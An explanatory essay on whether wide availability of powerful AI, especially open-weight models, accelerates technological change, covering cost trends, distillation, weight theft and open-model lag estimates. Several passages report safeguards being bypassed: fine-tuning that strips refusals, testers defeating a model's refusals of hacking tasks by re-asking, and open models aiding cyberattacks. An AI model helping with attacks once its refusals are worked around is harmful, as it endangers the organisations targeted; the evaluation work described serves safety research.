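# Widely available powerful AI and the pace of technological change

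## What is spreading, and what is meant by the pace of change

Powerful artificial intelligence (AI) is spreading from a few companies to a much larger number of firms, governments, laboratories and private individuals. Some of these systems can already do parts of scientific and engineering research. This has led to the worry that if many actors have such AI, inventions may come faster than society can handle them, and no one will be in a position to hold back the harmful ones. For example, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours says in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* that once AI automates research, people may be able to build powerful new weapons before anyone has robust protection against them.

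The same research could lengthen lives and make most goods cheap. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author take both prospects seriously. They worry that people would face large, hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, with little time for each, but they do not claim that very fast progress would be worse than the usual kind.

### Models, weights and compute

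An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train the model by running text, code and images through it while a program repeatedly adjusts the values, until the outputs come close to what the developers want. The resulting values are the model's weights. They are stored as numbers in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion weights, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

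Compute is the amount of calculation that chips perform. Training compute is used to make an AI model, and inference compute is used to run it each time somebody asks it a question. MacAskill and his co-author estimated in 2025 that the compute used in notable frontier training runs had grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010, and that the compute available for inference was growing by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. A person who downloads somebody else's model only has to pay to run it.

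A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. A model can lose this status without becoming less capable, because a better one has appeared. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and anyone with enough hardware can then run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells only the use of the model. Under the standard definition of open-source AI, a model must also come with an account of its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases checked met this requirement. This matters fairly little for the worry about spread, since a person can run and modify a model without knowing what data it was trained on.

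### Four ways of holding a capability

"Access" to a model can mean several things, and they differ in who can take it away.

Most people use a model as a service, through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets other software send requests). The weights stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can refuse a request or close an account, and a government can order it to. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two new models from the American developer Anthropic, and Anthropic took both offline days after unveiling them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

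Nobody can recall a downloaded copy in that way, but the licence and the hardware still limit its use. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot's licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, but requires a company that sells it as a service and bills more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. Terms like these bind firms within a court's jurisdiction. Hardware is a harder limit for a model of this size. News.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes that at one byte per weight, the file alone fills 2.8 terabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what a good laptop has. Users can rent the machines, which makes them somewhat dependent on a supplier again, though there are many suppliers. Small models don't need such machines. Mozilla's chief technology officer describes East African farmers who diagnose sick cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone and needs no signal.

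Anyone who has a model's weights can also change them. Further training on a modest amount of new data (fine-tuning) can add a skill or remove the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests, so the developer of an open-weight model can't count on its refusals lasting after release. Moonshot took a different precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro by cutting hacking data from the training before it released the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. By the company's own figures, the released version solves 81% of the problems in one hard security test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cut. Someone with suitable data and compute could try to train the lost skill back in.

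The last way is to train one's own model. This takes by far the most compute and expertise, and leaves the developer dependent on chip suppliers. But the developer can go on to build the next model, while a person with a downloaded copy has to wait for someone else to release one.

Proliferation means growth in the number of independent actors who can use a given AI capability without another party's continuing permission. A thousand groups running their own copies of an AI system count toward this number, but a million new subscribers to a service do not.

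### Four quantities that people confuse

People who discuss "AI progress" tend to conflate how capable the best systems are, how many actors have them, how widely they are used, and how fast new technology appears.

Capability at the frontier is the easiest to follow, because developers and outside testers publish scores on standard tests. The number of holders depends on what counts as holding, as explained above. Adoption is the use of a technology in firms, laboratories and public bodies, and it can lag far behind availability. Some authors call adoption "diffusion", while others use that word for proliferation. Measures of adoption also conflict. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*, relaying a CNBC report, gives two for late 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, Chinese laboratories' models produced 75% of the text over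 two weeks, while American models had 81% of app downloads during the third quarter.

The pace of technological change is the rate at which new technologies appear, and it has no agreed unit. MacAskill and his co-author compare it with the past, asking whether AI could bring "a century in a decade", meaning as much new technology in ten years as would appear in a hundred at the last century's rate. In their simple model, total research effort has to grow about 600-fold over the decade to make technology advance ten times as fast, because discoveries get harder as a field matures and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.

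Each of the four can rise without the others. Imagine one laboratory that keeps its best model to itself and sets ten thousand copies to work on open problems. Discoveries pour out, while the number of holders stays at one. Something close to this has happened in mathematics. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of a model that the company has not released, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. (A proof is a discovery and not yet a technology, which is one more distinction to keep in view.)

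If a billion people used an AI assistant every day to write letters and plan meals, adoption would be enormous even if nobody had invented anything. The number of holders can also jump on its own. In early November 2026, Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a site where people share models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Any well-equipped group could then have its own copy, but the release made the best model in the world no better. Frontier capability rises whenever a developer finishes a stronger model, even if the developer keeps it private.

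This is why evidence about one quantity settles little about another. For example, a finding that open-weight models are catching up helps show who has access to which AI capabilities, but not whether anyone discovers more as a result.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the worry becomes an argument for limiting access:

1. AI capabilities that matter for research spread to many independent actors.
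2. Their spread raises the rate at which new technology appears.
3. Society's absorption of new technology cannot keep up with that rate.
4. More actors, and more discoveries arriving at the same time, raise the chance of grave harm.
5. Limiting access to these capabilities would lower that chance at an acceptable cost.

Capabilities spread in the relevant sense only when many actors can use research-grade AI that nobody can switch off. These actors do not need the best model. Suppose some fixed level of ability is enough to help a small group design a dangerous pathogen. An open-weight model that trails the frontier by a few months will reach that level a few months late. Even if frontier models have improved further by then, the delay reduces the danger only if somebody used it to prepare.

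Wider access to AI speeds up discovery if the same stock of chips and models yields more inventions in ten thousand hands than in five. Newcomers could make this happen by bringing problems, data or laboratory equipment that the large developers lack, or by trying things that a cautious company would refuse. Wider access doesn't speed up discovery if newcomers mostly repeat each other's work, or where research waits on slow or costly experiments. MacAskill and his co-author name drug development and high-energy particle physics as fields where extra thinking helps less.

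Absorption is society's work of understanding, checking, regulating and defending against new technologies, and its pace matters only in relation to the pace of invention. MacAskill and his co-author point out that if everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. They expect trouble because human learning and institutional timetables do not speed up with the technology. The premise therefore requires that AI help inventors more than it helps the people who check and defend, and in some fields it helps both. OpenAI's researchers used a model named GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. They also sent 304 critical findings about the Linux operating system to its maintainers, with proposed patches, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.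 Whether absorption keeps up there depends on how fast the maintainers can test and install the patches.

The premise about grave harm joins two claims that need separate support. The first concerns the number of actors. A single company that holds a capability can prevent a harmful use by refusing it, but if a thousand groups hold the capability, all of them have to refuse. This matters only if one group can do great damage before the others contain it. The second claim concerns discoveries that arrive together, and it requires their harms to interact. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, says the combined damage has to be much greater than the sum of what each harm would do in isolation. For instance, a cyberattack that shuts hospitals kills more people during an epidemic than in an ordinary month. Bales aims to show only that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible enough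 to study, and he deliberately sets aside the possibility that AI strengthens defence more than attack.

Limits on access are worth having only if they work against the people they are meant for, and for long enough to matter. They keep tools from scientists and defenders as well as attackers, and they leave power with the few who still have access. MacAskill and his co-author recommend that frontier AI stay available to many parties, within and across countries, to prevent extreme concentration of power. Restricting outsiders' access also does not prevent accidents at the companies developing AI. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face in July 2026.

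A reader can accept some of these premises and reject others. The pace of change could rise sharply without any spread if a few laboratories made all the discoveries, and the forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* depends on the total amount of AI research effort, regardless of who runs it. Bales assumes nearly the opposite, with power in many hands and a pace people can still follow using AI tools and more agile institutions. Somebody who doubts that spread speeds up discovery may still fear wide access to weapons knowledge, while a reader who accepts every claim about danger may still think the limits are not worth their drawbacks.

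### The position in late 2026

The strongest models on sale are closed. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba all released new ones between 9 and 18 November, and customers can use them only through the companies' services, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Strong open-weight models are also available. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* puts them a matter of months behind and reports that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on a composite of test results, against 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Some developers now hold back their models' most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers. Anthropic sells one underlying model both as Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, and as Mythos 5.2, which is for organisations it has verified, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable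 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In training that model, Anthropic also deliberately limited some research skills that could directly speed up AI development, keeping them at about the level of its earlier Opus 5.5, according to Mynavi News's *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026).

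## How AI capabilities pass from a few developers to many actors

The argument starts from the premise that AI capabilities important for research spread to many independent actors. One reason to expect this is that existing capabilities keep getting cheaper to build. Training a program to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model based on such falling costs to show how old capabilities can spread while the same few developers keep finding new ones.

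### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

In their model, a developer spends i dollars on training. A function f_h turns the money into compute, and it depends on how much calculation a dollar buys. Another function, f_a, turns the compute into performance, and it depends on how good the training methods are. The performance p of the finished model is therefore

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance is what developers can measure directly, such as the share of test photographs a model classifies correctly. Capabilities are the real-world problems a model can solve, and they can appear suddenly as performance improves.

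Chips get cheaper and methods get better, so the same spending buys a better model next year than it does today. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect. It leads to the access effect, which is that a given level of performance costs less over time. If a certain level costs $10 million today, the same $10 million will buy more than that level next year. Since performance goes up with spending, a developer who only wants today's level can then pay less than $10 million.

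Both effects help everyone who trains models, so the developer with the largest budget stays ahead. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors and a "Capability X" that appears once performance passes some threshold. At first nobody can afford it. Then efficiency improves, and a developer with a huge budget crosses the threshold. Later improvements let a mid-sized company do the same, and then a private individual. By then the large developer has a much better model, which may have capabilities that neither of the others can afford.

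Interconnects, a newsletter that covers open models, describes them as perpetually catching up, because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. This lag is a commercial weakness, but it is little reassurance about dangerous capabilities, which people can misuse without the best model.

Pilz and colleagues add several factors to the basic model, including the possibility that performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more spending now barely improves them. Once performance reaches a ceiling, the leader stops improving while everyone else's costs keep falling, so the lead disappears.

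Leading developers' budgets are also growing. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. This spending widens the gap between the leaders and everyone else, but it doesn't slow the access effect, since the cost of matching an existing level of capability falls regardless of what the leaders spend to reach a higher one.

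Secrecy slows the spread of capabilities. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. When leading developers keep their methods secret, other developers benefit only through leaks, staff who change employers, or working out the methods again themselves. In the model, f_a is therefore lower for them than for the leaders.

Finally, the basic model assumes that actors only have the models they train themselves. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model pays nothing to train it, so Capability X can pass from the large developer to the private individual in an afternoon.

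Pilz and colleagues also mention an exception, important for biology, to the rule that large developers reach new capabilities first. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, used about a thousandth as much training compute as GPT-3, which came out the same year. A dangerous specialised model of this kind could first appear in a fairly small laboratory.

### How fast the cost falls

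How much any of this matters depends on the rate. Suppose a model with some capability costs $100 million to train, and the cost of matching it falls by the same factor every year:

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $33 million | $11 million | $1.2 million |
| Sixfold | $17 million | $2.8 million | $77,000 |
| Sixteenfold | $6.3 million | $390,000 | $1,500 |
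| Sixtyfold | $1.7 million | $28,000 | $8 |

At the threefold rate, a start-up with modest funding can train the model after four years, and at the sixfold rate, a person with some savings can train it by then.

Older evidence points to the slower end of the table. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute language models need for the same performance halves every 8.4 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a margin of error from about 1.9 to 4.8. The amount of computation a dollar buys from machine-learning chips also doubled about every two years, according to Pilz and colleagues. Together, the two trends give a gain of a little under fourfold a year.

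Recent estimates are higher and vary widely. In December 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated the yearly gain at about sixfold, with a range from 1 (no gain) to 50. The same month, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, estimated it at 16 to 60.

Efficiency is hard to measure partly because no single figure describes it. Some improvements save more compute the larger the training run is. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the Transformer, the design behind current language models, as an example. The measured savings depend at least as much on the choice of test. When developers trained smaller models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, they cut the compute needed by a factor of several on a set of hard science questions and by a factor of hundreds or more on a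 set of mathematics problems. The savings also depend on what researchers count. Those who compare the scores of different companies' models count savings from better data, or from copying a stronger model, as efficiency gains, while those who compare training methods on the same data exclude them.

Compounding the highest figures over several years would be a mistake. If costs fell sixtyfold every year, a $100 million model would cost about $8 after four years, which isn't credible. If costs do fall sixtyfold in some year, a good part of that presumably comes from gains that developers can make only once.

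If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor g every year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget should reach it log 10 / log g years after the leader. The lag is about 25 months at the threefold rate, 15 months at the sixfold rate and 7 months at the sixtyfold rate. A tenfold budget gap is realistic, since Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

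The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the frontier by roughly three to eight months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for instance, came out less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored almost as well on Epoch AI's combined index of test results. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much training compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Either training efficiency is improving at a rate close to the highest estimates or, more plausibly, the developers who trail the frontier are benefiting from the leaders' work.

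### The routes, and whether anyone can close them afterwards

Kembery uses the acronym SHADOW for the ways powerful AI could spread beyond a few large developers: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralised processes and open-weight models. Small models need so little compute that far more people can train and run them. Hidden models have dangerous capabilities but are not reported to the authorities. Augmented models have been improved after their original training. Decentralised processes spread the computing over scattered machines, so there is no large data centre to notice. Kembery worries that government oversight, which is built around huge training runs in huge data centres, would miss much of this.

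Since Kembery wrote in July 2024, open-weight models have done the most to spread capabilities, and the leading ones are large. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was already as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to the company's figure in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Small models follow later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes the organization's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. There is little public evidence about hidden models.

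An actor gains the most by training its own model, and much of the know-how can come from leading developers. Researchers move between companies and gossip, and once rivals know that something can be done, they try to reproduce it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Several other developers had similar models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers.

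Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a developer who understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would keep working during that time. Leaders also copy from followers, especially those who publish. Nobody can make a known method secret again, but followers still need chips for each new run, and governments can restrict access to chips.

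Open release gives recipients a finished model with the least effort. It also cannot be undone, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

Companies decide whether to share a model's weights with each release, however, and they sometimes change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by early 2026 his company, Meta, seemed to be backing away from them. Baidu moved towards open models and cited DeepSeek's success as a reason. In November 2026 Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Alibaba had unveiled the latest edition of its flagship Qwen series without releasing the weights. This followed a proposal by China's commerce ministry to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.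 Tencent did release a new model that month, but reduced its hacking abilities first.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, which copies part of the stronger model's ability. In February 2026, Anthropic accused its competitors DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fake accounts. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress comes from distillation, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

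Distillation works, and it doesn't take much data. Epoch AI says that developers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with around 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Smaller copies perform worse, and they lose some abilities faster than others. DeepSeek-R1 solves 97% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, and a copy with 1.5 billion weights still solves 84%. On graduate-level science questions, the score drops from 72% to 34%. A developer who wants only one narrow skill can therefore get it very cheaply, while broad ability needs a larger model and a lot of further training by trial and error.

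Epoch AI guesses, with little confidence, that distillation makes up for part but not all of a tenfold compute gap. Of the explanations *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers for how poorer developers keep up at all, distillation is the most convincing. The stronger model's developer can close the follower's accounts and hide the model's reasoning from users, which makes further copying harder, but the follower keeps the answers it has already collected and the model it trained on them. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model's outputs, so outsiders can't copy a model that its developer keeps to itself.

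A thief who steals weights gets a complete model, possibly one the developer never intended to release, and can remove its safeguards. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as the kind of actors who might attempt such a theft. The owner can't recover the copy. But unlike a company that publishes its weights, a thief has good reasons not to share them, so one theft may add only one holder. A successful theft might also stay secret, so it's hard for outsiders to judge how much theft contributes to the spread of AI capabilities.

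People can also make existing models more capable without a new release, by training them further on a narrow task, connecting them to other software or letting them work for longer. Tests on the day of release therefore set a lower bound on a model's capabilities. AISI tested open-weight models without special tuning and thinks its results slightly understate what the models can do. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of the hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by asking again. Only a company that runs the model as a service can stop such uses.

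### How far behind the open models are

Several measurements now show how long frontier capabilities take to appear in open-weight models. Epoch AI measured this lag for overall ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

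The length of the lag depends on how "not significantly better" is defined. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamplings of the test results. It counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is generous to the open model. If the open model must have the higher central estimate, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

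Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, probably because their developers train harder for the public ones. The index also leaves out any model without enough public results, and leading companies don't release everything they have.

An April 2026 evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is consistent with this. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, roughly twice Epoch's average for the period. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch tracked whichever open-weight model scored highest, while CAISI evaluated one model using its own tests.

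AISI measured only hacking. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest were tasks a data analyst might manage, and the hardest required ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests in simulated company networks. The one it describes in most detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that test as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

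That gives AISI's range of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because there are few of them, and no one defends the simulated networks. It also warns against applying the result to other capabilities.

The figure also doesn't show that open models will keep pace with the most recent advances. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. GLM-5.2 was roughly level with models from before those jumps. Kimi K3 followed in July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the latest frontier models. It was still stronger than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks, according to The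 Decoder. In October Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch's own hacking index, matched the frontier of six to seven months earlier. Epoch's index differs from AISI's, so this result is not good evidence that the gap widened over the summer.

Estimates from the end of 2026 differ on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one financial research test.

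The gap looks much wider on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 points on it, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65. Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt the index so that developers can't train on most of the test. Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the tests it added, as one would expect if Epoch is right about private questions. Raschka's figure of 93 days therefore probably understates the gap in practical ability.

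Tom's Hardware also suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months. It cites better defences against distillation and tighter American rules on renting out chips in Asian data centres, which have reportedly delayed Zhipu AI's releases. The reasoning behind this projection seems sound, since Chinese developers appear to depend heavily on rented chips and distillation.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argues that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company finds a new way to make models more useful and jumps ahead until the others work out what it did and catch up. If so, an average over five months is a fairly poor guide to how long the next capability will take to spread. It could take longer if it comes at the start of a cycle.

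### Whether holding the weights amounts to much

These figures measure when a capability becomes available, not how many people can use it. One could object that few people can, because the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro don't fit on any ordinary computer, running a large model costs money, and good results take skill. On this view, the spread of weights changes little, and power stays with whoever owns the data centres.

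Running costs are a weak part of this objection. AISI estimated that one long attempt at breaking into a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with older closed models. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices. Renting machines to run a private copy could cost more, but a small group could still easily afford costs of this order. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

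Skill is a more serious limit, at least for now. In AISI's 32-step test, GLM-5.2 kept up with a stronger model until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking knowledge or the ability to stick to a long plan. Either way, a novice could not have handed the whole operation over to it. People with hacking skills get more out of such models. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who say hackers have used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries.

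The objection is most convincing about scale. A company with ten times the compute can run ten times as many copies of a model and try far more ideas for the next one. According to Epoch AI, AI companies spend most of their compute on such experiments. The leaders can also use their best models for AI research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stays the same. A group with downloaded weights and a few rented machines cannot run thousands of research projects at once.

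The premise that powerful AI becomes widely available holds, after a delay of three to ten months, for uses that need only one competent model and a modest budget. The evidence is against it for industrial-scale research, which large developers are likely to keep to themselves as long as chips are scarce and expensive. Much ordinary science falls between these cases, and a small team with a months-old model might or might not discover something new there. The lag estimates can't settle this, because they rest on test scores and simulated attacks, and a model can do well on those without being much use in a laboratory.

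The spread also depends on a few companies' decisions to release weights. Thousands of groups may be running open-weight models, but they get the strong ones from companies such as Moonshot, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. If these companies stopped releasing weights, everyone would keep the models they have, but most could not get better ones until training became cheap enough for them to train their own.

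## Whether more actors with powerful AI means faster discovery

Open-weight models let a small team run a capable AI system a few months after the largest developers have one. The argument's next premise is that this spread makes new technology appear faster. That premise would be false if extra AI research didn't speed up discovery much, whoever did it. It would also be false if the research sped up discovery a great deal, but did so just as well in five companies as in ten thousand laboratories.

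### The case for a century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, contains the most developed argument that AI will speed up discovery. It begins by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI research effort, measured by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much, would grow at least 25-fold a year.

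MacAskill and Moorhouse got this 25-fold figure by multiplying the 2.5-fold yearly growth in inference compute by the roughly tenfold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of fixed ability. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost $0.04. The tenfold figure also agrees with trends in training. Training compute was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms added a threefold gain, so "effective" training compute was growing more than tenfold a year. As a rough rule, doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse left out improvements that developers make after the main training run. Anthropic informally estimated that those added another factor of three a year, which would raise the total to 75-fold.

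Fast growth in AI research effort makes little difference while AI does only a small part of the work. The world has roughly ten million human researchers. Suppose AI systems do the work of another 100,000, and that this grows 25-fold each year. They would do the work of 2.5 million researchers after one year and 62.5 million after two. Total research effort would rise by about a quarter in the first year and grow almost sixfold in the second.

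The argument therefore depends on AI reaching parity with human researchers, meaning that AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades. In their conservative scenario for the ten years after parity, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't help improve AI, but research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in total.

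Researchers have since updated several of the 2025 inputs, and on the whole the inputs have held up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress across all of training now range from 3.5-fold to tenfold, although one study's estimate for the main training stage alone is 2.5-fold for the largest models.

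In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is consistent with MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect progress to jump only when AI research effort nears parity with human effort. But it means that their inference from more AI effort to faster progress relies on a model fitted to human researchers.

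### How much discovery the extra effort buys

That model is the idea production function, which growth economists use to relate research effort to new knowledge:

new ideas = d × S^λ × A^φ

S is research effort, A is existing knowledge, and d is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much effort is lost to duplication. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work.

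| Increase in research effort | New ideas if λ = 1 | New ideas if λ = 0.75 | New ideas if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 times | 5.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 32 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 178 times | 32 times |

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a λ of 0.75, taken from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. The evidence for this value is thin, and other economists have shown only that λ is probably above 0.5. Ekerdt and Wu argue that about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers is really a fall in average ability, because the most able people go into research first. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, so λ might be higher for AI.

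The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas. If φ is positive, knowledge makes new ideas easier to find, as a new instrument might. If φ is negative, new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, because researchers have already found the easy ones. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the effective number of researchers grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. The values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use imply that φ is about −1.4.

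With φ that low, a one-time increase in research effort speeds up progress only temporarily, and a lasting speedup requires effort to keep growing. Suppose effort rises tenfold and then stays constant. Technology at first advances 5.6 times as fast as before. By the time the level of technology has doubled, the growth rate from the same effort has fallen by a factor of 5.3, almost back to its old level.

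Making a century of progress in a decade requires about 600 times the research effort, not ten times. To advance ten times as fast from the start, effort has to jump 21.5-fold, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. It then has to grow 40% a year, or another 29-fold over the decade, because ideas get harder to find. Multiplying the two increases puts effort at about 620 times its original level by the end of the decade.

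The ten-million-fold increase in the conservative scenario is far more than that, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would produce over three hundred years' worth of progress. But they assume that λ stays at 0.75 with ten million times as many researchers, and nobody has data from anywhere near that range. In a footnote they try a different function, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers gradually run out of useful work to do in parallel. The same increase then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas never get harder to find, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

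### The same effort in more hands

In the formula, S is the sum of everyone's effort, and there is no separate term for the number of actors. The same total effort gives the same S whether five companies or ten thousand groups supply it. More actors can therefore speed up discovery only by increasing total effort, reducing waste, or adding to the knowledge that researchers share.

The spread of powerful models adds fairly little to total research effort, because downloading a model creates no new chips. A university laboratory that pays to use a closed model can do about as much research with it as a laboratory that runs its own copy. The added effort comes mainly from people who cannot use closed models for their work. Some live in countries whose access a government has cut off, as the Trump administration did in June 2026. Others hold patient records that they are not allowed to send to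 an outside company, or need to change the model itself. These groups may do valuable work, but they are a small part of the world's research capacity.

A better argument is that more actors search more widely. People with different training try different things, and the most useful idea is often one that most experts consider a waste of time. Chester Carlson invented photocopying in 1938, and more than twenty companies turned it down before a research institute in Ohio agreed to develop it. If a single company had decided which inventions got money, photocopying would probably never have been developed. Similarly, a group that trains its own model can develop the AI research skills that Anthropic chose to limit.

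More actors also bring more local knowledge. A factory's engineers know which machine keeps failing and a plant breeder knows which disease is spreading, while researchers at a laboratory in San Francisco may not know that either problem exists. Competition gives all of them a reason to finish first.

Independent teams duplicate some of each other's work, which reduces the benefit of having more of them. Suppose 100 teams each pick one of 100 equally promising problems at random, without knowing what the others picked. Each team has a 0.99 chance of missing a given problem, so the chance that all 100 miss it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. On average, then, the teams cover about 63 problems, whereas a director who assigned each team a different problem would cover all 100.

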